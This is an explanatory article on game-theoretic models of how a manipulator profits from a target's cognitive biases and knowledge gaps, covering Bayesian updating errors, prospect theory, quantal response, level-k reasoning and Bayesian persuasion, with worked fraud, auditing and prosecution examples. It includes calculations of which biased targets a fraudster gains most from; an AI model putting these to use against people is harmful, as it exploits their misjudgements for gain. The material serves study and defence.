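# How adversaries exploit human biases and knowledge gaps: game-theoretic models and defences

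## What does it mean to exploit a bias or a knowledge gap in a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Its classical form assumes that everyone reasons without error. Behavioural game theory, which grew out of experiments in economics and psychology, drops that assumption and studies how people actually play. If a player makes predictable mistakes or knows less than an opponent, the opponent can plan around that weakness. Game theory can be used to calculate how much the opponent gains by doing so and how much the player loses.

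Three roles recur in this subject. The manipulator is the player who bases their strategy on another player's biases or knowledge gaps, whether for good or bad ends. That other player is the target. The designer, such as a platform, an employer or a regulator, sets the rules, the information or the interface before play begins.

### The parts of a game

A game consists of players, the strategies open to them and the payoffs that result. A strategy is a full plan of action and may include chance. For example, a goalkeeper who dives left at random half the time is playing a mixed strategy. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, in money or anything else. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In an equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing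 strategy alone.

Matching pennies is about the simplest game in which a player can lose by being predictable. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. An opponent who foresees any fixed choice can beat it. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads at random half the time, and each expects to earn 0. This is the value of the game, the average amount a player can secure whatever the opponent does. The survey chapter *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) traces the existence of such a value to the minimax theorem, which covers zero-sum games (one side's winnings are the other side's losses) as long as the players may randomise.

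In matching pennies, both players choose at the same moment. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the follower observes it and responds. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) stresses that the leader must be unable to backtrack on this commitment. Suppose a tax office can audit a return at a cost of 1. A taxpayer who cheats takes 4 from the office if not audited and loses 12 if audited. An audit recovers the missing tax, but the office keeps none of the fine. If both sides decide at once, then in equilibrium the office audits a quarter of the time, the taxpayer cheats a quarter of the time, and each return costs the office 1 on average. If the office instead publicly commits to auditing slightly more than a quarter of returns, cheating loses the taxpayer money on average, so the taxpayer stays honest and the office's average cost per return falls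 to about 0.25.

The office in this example gains purely by moving first, not from any mistake by the taxpayer. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) describes this advantage as available in many settings and often larger when the leader can commit to a randomised strategy. According to *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), models of computer security often cast the defender as the leader because it is cautious to assume that an attacker will study the defences before choosing where to strike.

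Many games also contain a fact that one player does not know. Game theorists give that player a belief, meaning a probability for each possibility, which the player revises as evidence arrives. The correct way to revise it is Bayes' rule, which multiplies each possibility's initial probability by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose 10 of 100 used cars have a hidden engine fault. A quick test fails 8 of the 10 faulty cars, but it also fails 18 of the 90 sound ones. So 26 cars fail, 8 of them are faulty, and a car that fails has about a 31 percent chance of being faulty. An owner who forgets how rare the fault is may see that the test catches 80 percent of faulty cars and conclude that a car that fails is 80 percent likely to be faulty.

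### Capability gaps and biases

A cognitive gap is any difference between two players in knowledge, skill or freedom from bias that one of them can use. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, sort these gaps by source. Capability gaps come from differences in what they call cognitive capabilities, which are knowledge, education, expertise or access to information. Other gaps come from cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from sound inference or choice. Examples include confirmation bias, the habit of holding on to a first belief against the evidence, and base-rate neglect, the car owner's error.

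The distinction matters mostly for choosing a remedy. A thorough inspection report closes a capability gap by telling the owner whether this car is sound, but it leaves the bias in place, so the owner will still misread the next quick test. The distinction is not always clear. Yang and Zhu list rational inattention as a bias, but someone who skips information because reading it would take more effort than the information is worth is arguably not making a mistake.

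### Exploitation gain and the target's loss

The exploitation gain is what the manipulator earns beyond what it would earn against an unbiased and fully informed target. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, use matching pennies to show both the gain and its danger. Let *y* be the probability that the target shows heads, and *x* the probability that the manipulator, who wins on a match, shows heads. The coins match with probability *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) and differ the rest of the time, so the manipulator's average payoff per round simplifies to

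(2*y* − 1)(2*x* − 1).

Suppose the target shows heads 60 percent of the time. The first bracket is then 0.2, and the manipulator does best by always showing heads, which makes the second bracket 1. The manipulator wins 60 rounds in 100 and loses 40, earning 0.2 per round. A target who mixed evenly would have lost nothing, so the exploitation gain and the target's loss are both 0.2. A manipulator who mixed evenly would have earned nothing, because the second bracket would be zero whatever the target did.

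In any zero-sum game, the most a player can gain by exploiting an opponent is the payoff of a best response to the opponent's actual strategy, minus the value of the game (Li and Huang, 2026, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*). A player who uses an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least the value of the game but gives up some or all of that gain.

Pursuing the gain is risky because a manipulator who always shows heads is now more predictable than the target. If the target notices and switches to tails, every round is a mismatch and the manipulator loses 1 per round. Each of these losses cancels the gain from five rounds before the switch. Showing heads is therefore worthwhile only while the manipulator is more than five-sixths sure that the target has not switched.

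The more predictable the target, the more a manipulator can win. A 60–40 lean yields 0.2 per round, but a fixed rule can yield nearly the maximum payoff. Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, studied a player who always chooses whatever would have beaten the opponent's previous move. Their manipulator does not know which move beats which and never sees a score. It plays each move once, and the target's next move reveals what beats it. The manipulator can then predict and counter every reply. In rock-paper-scissors, this learning takes four rounds, and the manipulator wins every round after that. Against a player who commits the gambler's fallacy, always preparing for the move that seems overdue, it wins every round from the ninth on. These are theorems about opponents who follow one rule without variation and never notice that they are being exploited. People are less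 predictable, so the results are an upper limit on what a manipulator could win from them.

Gain and loss coincide in these games only because one side's winnings come straight out of the other's pocket. They can come apart. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, uses a lopsided version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt introduced in 2001. With a base prize of $10, the payoffs (Row's first, then Column's) are:

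| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium Row plays Top half the time, because any uneven mix would let Column gain by favouring one side. The $80 prize should not change that. Column plays Left one time in eight, and Row then averages $18.75 and Column $15. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, which had the same payoff ratios, 96 percent of the people in Row's seat chose Top. Foster found the same bias towards the big prize in six language models, which chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. A Column player who expected Row to choose Top 96 percent of the time, and so always chose Right, would average $19.60, a gain of $4.60. Row would average $10.40, a loss of $8.35. Row's loss exceeds Column's gain by $3.75, so measuring the harm by the manipulator's profit would miss almost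 half of it.

Choosing Top is the best response to any Column player who picks Left more than one time in eight. A player who chooses Top does badly only when Column anticipates it.

In the used-car example, a single gain can come from both a lack of information and a bias. Suppose a sound car is worth $10,000 and a faulty one $2,000. A dealer has inspected a car closely and knows it is sound, although it failed the quick test. An owner who also knew this would accept no less than $10,000. An owner who knows only the test result and applies Bayes' rule would value the car at about $7,540, while one who believes it is 80 percent likely to be faulty would sell it for $3,600. If the dealer pays $3,600, the exploitation gain is $6,400, of which about $2,460 comes from the owner's lack of information and $3,940 from the owner's bias. This calculation assumes that the owner infers nothing from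 the offer, whereas a warier owner would wonder why a dealer wants a car that has just failed a test.

Any such figure depends on what the manipulator would earn against a faultless target. If a game has several equilibria, those earnings vary with the one the analyst picks. In a Stackelberg game, the right comparison is with a faultless follower who faces the same leader. Otherwise the 0.75 that the tax office saved by committing would count as exploitation, even though the taxpayer had no weakness to exploit.

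### Cognitive arbitrage

Yang and Zhu call exploiting a cognitive gap between two minds "cognitive arbitrage". The term is an analogy to financial arbitrage, in which a trader exploits a price gap by buying an asset in one market and immediately selling it for more in another.

Yang and Zhu took the term from *Cognitive Arbitrage*, Bicknell and Jetton's essay on military and commercial influence, but they use it differently. The essay is about timing. People cope less well as the variety of events around them grows, so an observer who measures that variety can choose when to act. In the essay's example, a neighbourhood with 80 crimes of four kinds demands a wider range of responses from a city than one with 100 crimes of two kinds. Yang and Zhu focus on the difference between two players, though they also consider timing, because an intruder may work out the deception and close the gap.

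The comparison with finance is weakest on risk. Textbook arbitrage is riskless and needs no capital, but Shleifer and Vishny (1997) pointed out in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that almost all real arbitrage needs capital and is usually risky. Exploiting a person resembles real arbitrage. The matching-pennies player who always shows heads gains 0.2 while the target stays the same and loses 1 when the target changes. Yang and Zhu's simulations do favour the manipulator, a network defender that earned most against intruders with base-rate neglect, less against those with confirmation bias, and least against those who followed Bayes' rule. But the intruders were simulated, and the defender knew in advance which bias it faced, which few real manipulators can count on.

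### Skill, persuasion, lies and luck

Exploiting a player means changing your strategy to take advantage of that particular player. A poker player who follows an equilibrium strategy also makes money when an opponent blunders, but this is ordinary skill rather than exploitation, because they would play the same cards the same way against a champion. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of a poker program trained to take advantage of weak play, includes an opponent that folds every hand. The best reply is to bet every time, whatever the cards, and collect the starting pot. Nobody would play that way against an opponent who sometimes calls.

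An honest persuader can also profit from superior knowledge. A mechanic who shows a driver a worn brake pad and then sells a new one uses expertise to make a sale. But the driver does what a fully informed driver would have done, so the exploitation gain is zero.

Lying and exploitation overlap but are not the same. The dealer who bought the car for $3,600 could have done so without saying anything false, since the car did fail the test. A seller who falsely swears that a car has never crashed makes no extra money from a buyer who knows that every seller swears it. Zhang and colleagues define deception as a technique for causing false beliefs, which includes telling misleading truths.

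Luck is the hardest of these to rule out in practice. Someone who always shows heads against an even mixer has an expected gain of zero, yet will finish 100 rounds at least 20 points ahead about one time in 35. A 20-point lead is also what the same play would earn on average against the 60–40 target, so a single winning streak is poor evidence that anyone has found a weakness. Group averages can hide real weaknesses. Foster notes that in laboratory games the overall frequencies often come close to equilibrium while individual players stray from it, so a group that looks balanced may contain many players whom a patient opponent could predict. Tennis players and penalty takers, who play such games often and for high stakes, come closer to the equilibrium mix.

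### The same sums for a fraudster and a defender

These calculations work the same way whether the exploiter is a criminal or a defender. Zhang and colleagues cover both phishing, in which a criminal passes off a fake email or website as genuine, and honeynets, decoy networks that defenders build to waste an intruder's time. Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, use the car owner's error against network intruders, with professional security testers as the subjects. In military writing, Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, describe attackers and defenders under the same three headings: objectives, capabilities, and cost and efficiency.

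A payoff table records what each player gets, but not whether the target agreed to play or had any right to what they lost. A poker player who folds too often chose to play knowing that others would try to take advantage. A pensioner who answers a fraudulent call made no such choice, and an intruder fooled by a decoy was trespassing. The exploitation gain could be the same in all three cases, so we need law or ethics to judge whether the exploitation is legitimate.

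That judgement is harder when the designer is also a player. Yang and Zhu's defender configures the network on which it plays against the intruder. Similarly, a company that writes its own cancellation page sets the rules for its customers and profits if they give up halfway.

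## How are human biases written into a game?

To calculate an exploitation gain, an analyst needs a formula for the target's mistakes. A player forms beliefs about the facts, puts a value on each outcome, predicts what the other players will do and then chooses. The player can make an error at any of these four steps. Each model below changes one part of the calculation and adds one or two parameters that set the size of the error. At one setting of the parameters, the error usually disappears and the player makes no mistakes, as classical game theory assumes.

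### Errors in beliefs

Suppose 2 percent of the messages a person receives are fraudulent. A warning sign, such as a misspelt sender address, appears in 80 percent of frauds and 10 percent of honest messages. Out of 1,000 messages, 16 frauds and 98 honest messages carry the sign. By Bayes' rule, a message with the sign therefore has a 16 in 114 chance, or 14 percent, of being a fraud.

Yang and Zhu write two biases as changes to this rule. A target with confirmation bias ends up somewhere between the old belief and the correct new one:

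new belief = *m* × old belief + (1 − *m*) × Bayesian belief

The weight *m* runs from 0, where the target follows Bayes' rule, to 1, where the target never learns. At *m* = 0.5, the target's belief is 8 percent, halfway between 2 percent and 14 percent.

Yang and Zhu model base-rate neglect by dropping the target's prior belief from Bayes' rule, so the target considers only how well each possibility explains the evidence. The sign is eight times as common in frauds as in honest messages, so this target believes the message is 89 percent likely to be a fraud. A Bayesian would reach the same figure if half of all messages were fraudulent.

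Whether these errors matter depends on what the target does next. Suppose that answering an honest message is worth $50 and answering a fraud costs $450. The target then gains on average by answering whenever the chance of fraud is below 10 percent.

| Target | Belief in fraud, sign present | Belief in fraud, no sign | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 14% | 0.5% | Answers only messages without the sign |
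| Confirmation bias (*m* = 0.5) | 8% | 1.2% | Answers everything |
| Base-rate neglect | 89% | 18% | Answers nothing |

Over 100 messages, the Bayesian earns $4,230 on average, the target with confirmation bias $4,000, and the one who neglects base rates nothing. A fraudster would much prefer the target with confirmation bias to the Bayesian, because that target answers every fraud, even those with a misspelt address, while the Bayesian answers only the one in five without one.

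The target who neglects base rates is safe from this fraudster but vulnerable to other manipulators. A company that would rather not pay refunds gains if customers ignore its refund notices. A dishonest repair service could gain even more by offering to undo the $450 of damage that a fraud would cause, after the target has answered a message that carried the sign. A Bayesian would pay up to $63 for this, while the target who neglects base rates would pay up to $400.

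The two biases also have different effects over time. If the same sender's next message carries the sign too, and the two signs are independent, a Bayesian's belief in fraud rises to 57 percent. The target with confirmation bias, who applies the rule again starting from 8 percent, reaches 25 percent and stops answering. Confirmation bias therefore gives the manipulator only limited extra time. Yang and Zhu's formula for base-rate neglect drops the target's prior belief at each step, and with it everything the target learned earlier, so a manipulator only has to control the latest piece of evidence. Even after ten suspicious messages, one clean message returns this target's belief in fraud to 18 percent.

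The weighted average is a crude model of confirmation bias, because it slows learning even from evidence that supports the old belief. A message with no sign of fraud supports the target's belief that the sender is honest, yet after reading it the target still thinks fraud more than twice as likely as a Bayesian would. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) instead makes the strength of a person's reaction depend on how far the new evidence is from what they expected.

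*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) uses a more flexible rule from the economist David Grether, who introduced it in 1980. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of fraud divided by the probability of honesty:

new odds = (likelihood ratio)ᵃ × (old odds)ᵇ

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears in frauds than in honest messages, which is 8 here. The old odds of fraud are 2 to 98, or 1/49. When both exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. If *a* is below 1, the person reacts too little to the evidence, and if it is above 1, they react too much. If *b* is below 1, the person neglects the base rate, and if it is 0, they ignore the old odds. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, the person estimates a 53 percent chance of fraud.

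One person can both neglect base rates and react too little to evidence. With both exponents at 0.5, the answer is 29 percent, so someone who reacts too weakly to the warning sign still overestimates the danger. This helps explain why experiments can find both errors. The psychologist Ward Edwards gave a well-known example of underreaction in 1968, using one urn with 70 percent red chips and another with 30 percent. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. The chance that it is the mostly red urn is 97 percent, but Edwards reported that most people guess 70 to 80 percent. In Grether's rule, this corresponds to an *a* of roughly 0.25 to 0.4.

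### Errors in values

A person with accurate beliefs may still weigh up the outcomes strangely. The leading model is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. An ordinary expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory replaces each outcome *x* with a felt value *v*(*x*) and each probability *p* with a decision weight *w*(*p*):

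felt value of a gamble = sum of *w*(*p*) × *v*(*x*) over all outcomes

*Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) sets the felt value of a gain of *x* at *x*⁰·⁸⁸ and that of an equal loss at −2.25 × *x*⁰·⁸⁸. The exponent makes each extra dollar matter a little less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. Someone with these parameters would turn down a coin flip that risked $100 unless the prize was at least about $250.

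The usual weighting function, which Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, also use, is

*w*(*p*) = *p*ᵍ / (*p*ᵍ + (1 − *p*)ᵍ)¹ᐟᵍ

At *g* = 1, the weights equal the true probabilities. At *g* = 0.64, the value Żychowski and Mańdziuk use, the person overweights unlikely outcomes and underweights nearly certain ones. A 1 percent chance gets a weight of 4.9 percent, and a 99 percent chance gets a weight of 93 percent.

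Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a sure dollar and a 1 percent chance of $100. Both are worth $1 on average, but people tend to prefer the gamble. With the parameters above, the gamble feels as good as about $3.24 in cash. A company that owes each customer a $3 refund could instead offer a 1-in-100 draw for $100 and save $2 per customer on average.

If the customer had to buy the ticket, they would pay at most about $1.29, because a price that feels like a loss counts 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. What a person counts as a loss depends on the starting point they compare with. The formula does not set that starting point, and whoever words the offer can influence it.

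Wu and colleagues use prospect theory to plan the defence of a set of places against opportunistic criminals. In their small example, a criminal has two options, worth 2.5 and 2.3 on average. Prospect theory's distortions make these look like 1.86 and 2.07, so the worse option looks better. They then assume that the criminal picks each option with a probability proportional to how good it looks, which means choosing the worse option about 53 percent of the time. If the criminal saw the values accurately but chose by the same rule, the figure would be 48 percent. The bias reverses the criminal's ranking but changes only about one decision in twenty, because the rule already leads the criminal to choose the worse option almost half the time.

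### Errors in choice

Quantal response is a model of this haphazardness. People choose better options more often, but not always, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the most common version, if option *i* has an expected payoff of *u*ᵢ, then

probability of choosing *i* = exp(λ*u*ᵢ) / sum of exp(λ*u*ₖ) over all options *k*

The parameter λ measures precision. At 0 the person chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. If there are two options and one has a payoff 1 higher than the other, a person with λ = 0.8 picks the better one 69 percent of the time. The value of λ depends on the unit of payoff, so a λ of 0.8 with payoffs in dollars is the same as 0.008 with payoffs in cents.

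A plan designed for a perfect opponent can do badly against a noisy one. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two shops each night, and a burglar knows how often the guard watches each. If the burglar robs shop A while it is unguarded, the burglar gains 1 and the owner loses 10. At shop B, the burglar gains 3 and the owner loses 2. Nobody gains or loses anything if the guard is there. Against a perfect burglar, the owner's best plan is to have the guard spend slightly more than a quarter of nights at A, which is just enough to make the burglar choose B. But the two shops are then almost equally attractive, so a noisy burglar goes to A about half the time.

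| Owner's plan | Average loss to a perfect burglar | Average loss to a noisy burglar (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A just over 25% of nights | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Guard A 75% of nights | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The second plan is close to the best available against the noisy burglar, but the owner still loses more with it than he would have lost to a perfect burglar, so the exploitation gain is negative. When a game is not zero-sum, an opponent's mistakes can hurt the player who plans for them.

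Security researchers often use a variant called subjective utility quantal response. It keeps the formula above but replaces λ*u*ᵢ with a score:

score = *w*₁ × chance of being caught + *w*₂ × reward + *w*₃ × penalty

The score adds up what the attacker can see, giving each part its own weight, as a person might when judging a target quickly. A true expected payoff would instead multiply the reward by the chance of success. Researchers estimate the three weights from past attacks.

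Thanh Nguyen and colleagues introduced this variant in 2013 and tested it in experiments where 547 people played 11,102 security games. Defence plans based on it outperformed the leading method that did not model the attacker. The researchers also tested security intelligence experts, who chose more rationally than online workers. Against these experts, plans based on the variant still did better than plans that assumed perfect rationality. Experiments with professional hackers can test whether such results carry over to real network intruders.

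### Errors in predicting other players

The remaining error is misjudging how other people reason. In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, since at any higher average each player would want to go lower.

The level-k model assumes that people reason towards this answer but stop early. A level-0 player picks at random without thinking about the others, so level-0 choices average 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and chooses 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and chooses 22. In general, a player at level *k* chooses the best response to players at level *k* − 1. Everyone above level 0 therefore believes they have thought exactly one step further than everyone else.

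The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, drops this odd belief. Its players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The share of players at level *k* is

exp(−τ) × τᵏ / *k*!

where τ is the average number of steps. *General Social Agents* (2025) takes τ = 1.5 from Camerer and colleagues, who found that it often predicted choices accurately across many games and groups. About 22 percent of players are then at level 0, 33 percent at level 1 and 25 percent at level 2. A level-2 player expects four level-0 players for every six at level 1, and so chooses 27 instead of 22.

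Large newspaper contests based on the guessing game give evidence of how many steps of reasoning people take. When the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran one in 2005, 19,196 people entered and the average guess was about 33, so the winning number was close to 22. A reader who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared contests in British, Spanish and German publications with laboratory groups of students and game theorists. One, two and three steps of reasoning were common in every group, but only newspaper readers and game theorists chose the equilibrium in large numbers.

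Experiments in other games also tend to find one or two steps of reasoning. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) cites a 1997 study of first-round guesses in which levels 1 and 2 made up 73 percent of players and level 3 less than 5 percent. Gill and Rosokha's own experiment used a harder game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Before each of 25 repeated games, the 394 students chose one of ten strategies, such as always betraying or copying the partner's last move. In the first and last games, they also estimated how common each strategy was among the other students.

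In the first game, 15 percent of the students fitted only level 1 and 20 percent only level 2. By the last game, the figures were 8 percent and 33 percent. Reasoning depth can therefore change over repeated games, so a manipulator who measures it once may have an outdated estimate after a couple of dozen games. Students with higher scores on a test of logical reasoning were more likely to be at level 2.

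### Can the data tell the models apart?

About a third of Gill and Rosokha's students fitted both levels in the first game, and another 31 percent fitted neither. These shares depend on how much error the researchers allow, because almost nobody fits either level if they allow too little and almost everybody fits both if they allow too much. They chose the amount that placed the most students in exactly one level, which favours the model.

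Choices alone would have revealed even less. A student who always betrays might be a level-1 player who thinks the others choose at random, or a level-2 player who expects them always to betray. Gill and Rosokha could tell the two apart only because they had also asked students about their beliefs. A manipulator usually sees only the target's choices, and so usually can't make this distinction.

The *Politiken* average has the same weakness as evidence. A crowd that followed the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 would average about 33.5, and one made up entirely of level-1 players would average 33.3, so telling them apart requires the full distribution of guesses.

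Different belief models can also predict the same belief. In the fraud example, the target with confirmation bias put the chance of fraud at 8 percent after one warning sign. Under Grether's rule, so would a person who reacts too weakly to evidence (*a* = 0.70) and one who relies too heavily on the base rate (*b* = 1.16). If the message had carried no warning sign, the three would put the chance at 1.2, 0.7 and 0.2 percent, but few people could report their beliefs precisely enough to show the difference. After a second warning sign, the three would be at 25, 27 and 32 percent. All of them would stop answering, so a fraudster who planned to send two such messages would not need to know which model was right.

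In other cases, it matters which bias a person has. Gonzalez-Fernandez points out that a person who neglects base rates may change their mind after a reminder of the true rate, whereas a person with confirmation bias may stick with the same choice. To separate such biases, Gonzalez-Fernandez asked people to guess the percentage of red balls in an urn, which was one of 99 with different mixtures. After each of two sets of draws, people reported how likely they thought each range of answers was, which reveals more than a single best guess. In a simple model with two biases, the group as a whole neglected base rates and overreacted to evidence. In a model that allowed for more biases, the overreaction disappeared but the base-rate neglect remained.

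The results for individuals differed again. The most common bias was the hot-hand fallacy, which here means reading too much into a streak. Most biases cancelled out across the group.

*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of the choice models. The researchers collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games with two players and two options each. Nobody played the same game twice or learned the results until the end. They scored each model on a scale where 0 means predicting no better than random choice and 100 means predicting as well as a neural network trained directly on the choices.

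| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium with perfect players | 24 |
| Equilibrium with noisy players | 76.5 |
| Level 1, with noise and risk aversion | 82 |
| Level 2, with noise, risk aversion and a separate belief about the other player's noise | 86 |
| Level 3, with the same additions | 86.5 |
| Equilibrium with noisy players and the same additions | 86 |

Assuming perfect rationality predicted people's choices worse than assuming a coin flip, judged by average squared error alone (0.163 against 0.088). The bottom three models are practically tied, although they make quite different assumptions about how players think. One assumes two steps of reasoning, another assumes three, and the last assumes that each player's beliefs have settled into an equilibrium. Żychowski and Mańdziuk similarly saw no consensus in the security literature in 2021 on which model best reflects human bias.

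Zhu and colleagues kept only games with at least one equilibrium in which no player randomises. This excludes matching pennies and similar games, where being predictable is most dangerous. A score of 86 on this test therefore doesn't establish that a model can predict what a penalty taker will do.

### Does a bias carry over from one task to another?

The same data suggest that noise depends heavily on the game. When Zhu and colleagues let a neural network adjust the noise settings to each game while keeping everyone at level 2, the score rose from 86 to 96. People chose less precisely when the payoffs varied widely, when one player stood to win far more than the other, and when finding the equilibrium took more steps. They chose more precisely when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. In a second experiment with 1,008 new participants and 500 new games, people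 took longer and felt less sure in games that these features marked as complex, although the correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24. A λ estimated in an easy game will therefore overstate how precisely the target chooses in a hard one.

Biases in people's beliefs also depend on the task. In abstract problems about urns, people tend to rely too much on the prior, or base rate, and react too little to evidence. In story problems, such as one about a witness who identifies a taxi, they tend to neglect the base rate. A manipulator who measured a target's bias with urn problems and planned a fraud around the result might get the direction of the error wrong.

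### Learning the target's model from past play

A manipulator can estimate the parameters from a record of the target's past choices. The usual method is to pick a model, such as quantal response, and find the λ that makes the recorded choices most likely. This works only if the target has habits to find. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) examined rock-paper-scissors data from 90 people and found that the next move of 36 of them depended detectably on whether they had just won, lost or tied. Chance alone would produce about four or five such people at the usual statistical threshold. The other 54 may have had patterns of another kind, or none that a short record could reveal.

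People can also learn an opponent's habits, though slowly. One program repeated its winning moves and, after a loss, switched to whatever would beat its own last move. Human players finished only two wins ahead of it on average. They finished about six ahead of another program that repeated its losing moves and changed its winning ones. A player who knew either rule could have won nearly every round.

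Żychowski and Mańdziuk train a neural network to predict how well a defence plan will do, using pairs of plans and results instead of a model of how the attacker thinks or what the attacker wants. A search program then generates many plans, keeps the ones the network rates highest and combines them into new ones. They tested this method on 90 computer-security games against three kinds of simulated attacker. One followed quantal response, another followed prospect theory, and the third saw the defender's guarding probabilities as more even than they were, so that a 90–10 split between two targets looked like 70–30.

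The method did better overall than planning for a perfectly rational attacker, but the benefit depended on the size of the game. In one-step games with four targets and the attacker who saw probabilities as too even, the learned plans scored −0.469. Plans that assumed perfect rationality scored −0.470, and plans made with full knowledge of the bias scored −0.468, so there was almost nothing to gain. Larger games leave more room for improvement but are harder to learn. On a payoff scale from −1 to 1, the network's average error in predicting the defender's payoff grew from at most 0.01 with four targets to between 0.10 and 0.25 with 128. Attackers who followed prospect theory were the hardest to predict, probably because that model distorts both probabilities and payoffs.

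The network also had 5,000 examples for each game, covering randomly chosen defence plans, and each simulated attacker followed one rule throughout. A real defender has far fewer attacks to learn from, and nearly all of them are responses to the few plans it has used. Its records may also mix many attackers with different habits, some of whom will have changed their approach after being caught.

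## How can a sender profit from a receiver who updates beliefs wrongly?

A manipulator who understands how a target learns from evidence can profit by choosing what evidence the target sees. Economists call the manipulator the sender and the target the receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard model, in which the sender decides how to investigate a question but can't falsify the result, and the receiver follows Bayes' rule.

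### The prosecutor and the judge

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and so convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50 percent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report everything they reveal. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

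With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, that is 300 guilty and 300 innocent people. The judge knows that 700 of the 1,000 are innocent, but sees that an incriminated defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and so convicts all 600.

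Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor only by requiring that the judge's beliefs after the investigation average out to the belief before it. Here the judge ends up 50 percent sure of guilt in 60 percent of cases and sure of innocence in the rest, which averages to a 30 percent belief in guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that any set of beliefs with the right average can be produced by some investigation. The prosecutor therefore makes incriminating results just strong enough to convict, because stronger results would require a larger share of those convicted to be guilty, and so allow fewer convictions.

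The judge gets 700 verdicts right, as many as by acquitting everyone without hearing evidence. The investigation is informative, but the prosecutor captures all of its value. A fully informed judge would convict 30 percent of defendants, so the exploitation gain is 30 percentage points. This judge reasons perfectly, so the whole gain comes from a capability gap.

### Adding a bias

In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2022) extended the model to receivers who update their beliefs wrongly. They describe a bias with a distortion function *D*. If the correct updated belief is ν, the receiver believes *D*(ν) instead. The sender updates correctly and knows *D*.

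Suppose the sender cares only about what the receiver does, and earns *v*(*q*) when the receiver acts on a belief of *q*. The sender then chooses correct beliefs ν₁, ν₂ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, to maximise

*p*₁*v*(*D*(ν₁)) + *p*₂*v*(*D*(ν₂)) + …

subject to *p*₁ν₁ + *p*₂ν₂ + … = the prior belief.

A string stretched tightly over the graph of the sender's payoff *v*(*D*(ν)) against ν traces the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph. The height of this curve at the prior is the most the sender can earn. Constructing the curve is called concavification.

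In the prosecutor's case, the graph is flat at 0 until the evidence is strong enough to convict, at some correct belief ν*, where it jumps to 1. The string runs straight from the origin to the top of that jump, so

conviction rate = 0.3 / ν*.

In a simple family of biases, ν* depends on the judge's responsiveness to evidence, *r*. The judge's belief is 0.3 + *r*(ν − 0.3), or 0 if that is negative. A judge with *r* = 1 follows Bayes' rule. A judge with *r* = 0.8 puts 20 percent weight on the prior, which is the weighted average used earlier to model confirmation bias. A judge with *r* = 1.25 overreacts by 25 percent. The belief reaches 50 percent when ν equals ν* = 0.3 + 0.2/*r*.

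| Judge | Correct belief needed to convict | Conviction rate | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears no evidence | – | 0% | 70% |
| Bayes' rule (*r* = 1) | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Cautious (*r* = 0.8) | 55% | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| Very cautious (*r* = 0.5) | 70% | 42.9% | 87.1% |
| Overreacting (*r* = 1.25) | 46% | 65.2% | 64.8% |
| Partly neglects the base rate | 39.6% | 75.8% | 54.2% |

The last judge follows Grether's rule with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, so he gives the evidence its proper weight but uses the square root of the prior odds. In every row except the first, the judge convicts all the guilty defendants, so the only wrong verdicts are convictions of innocent people.

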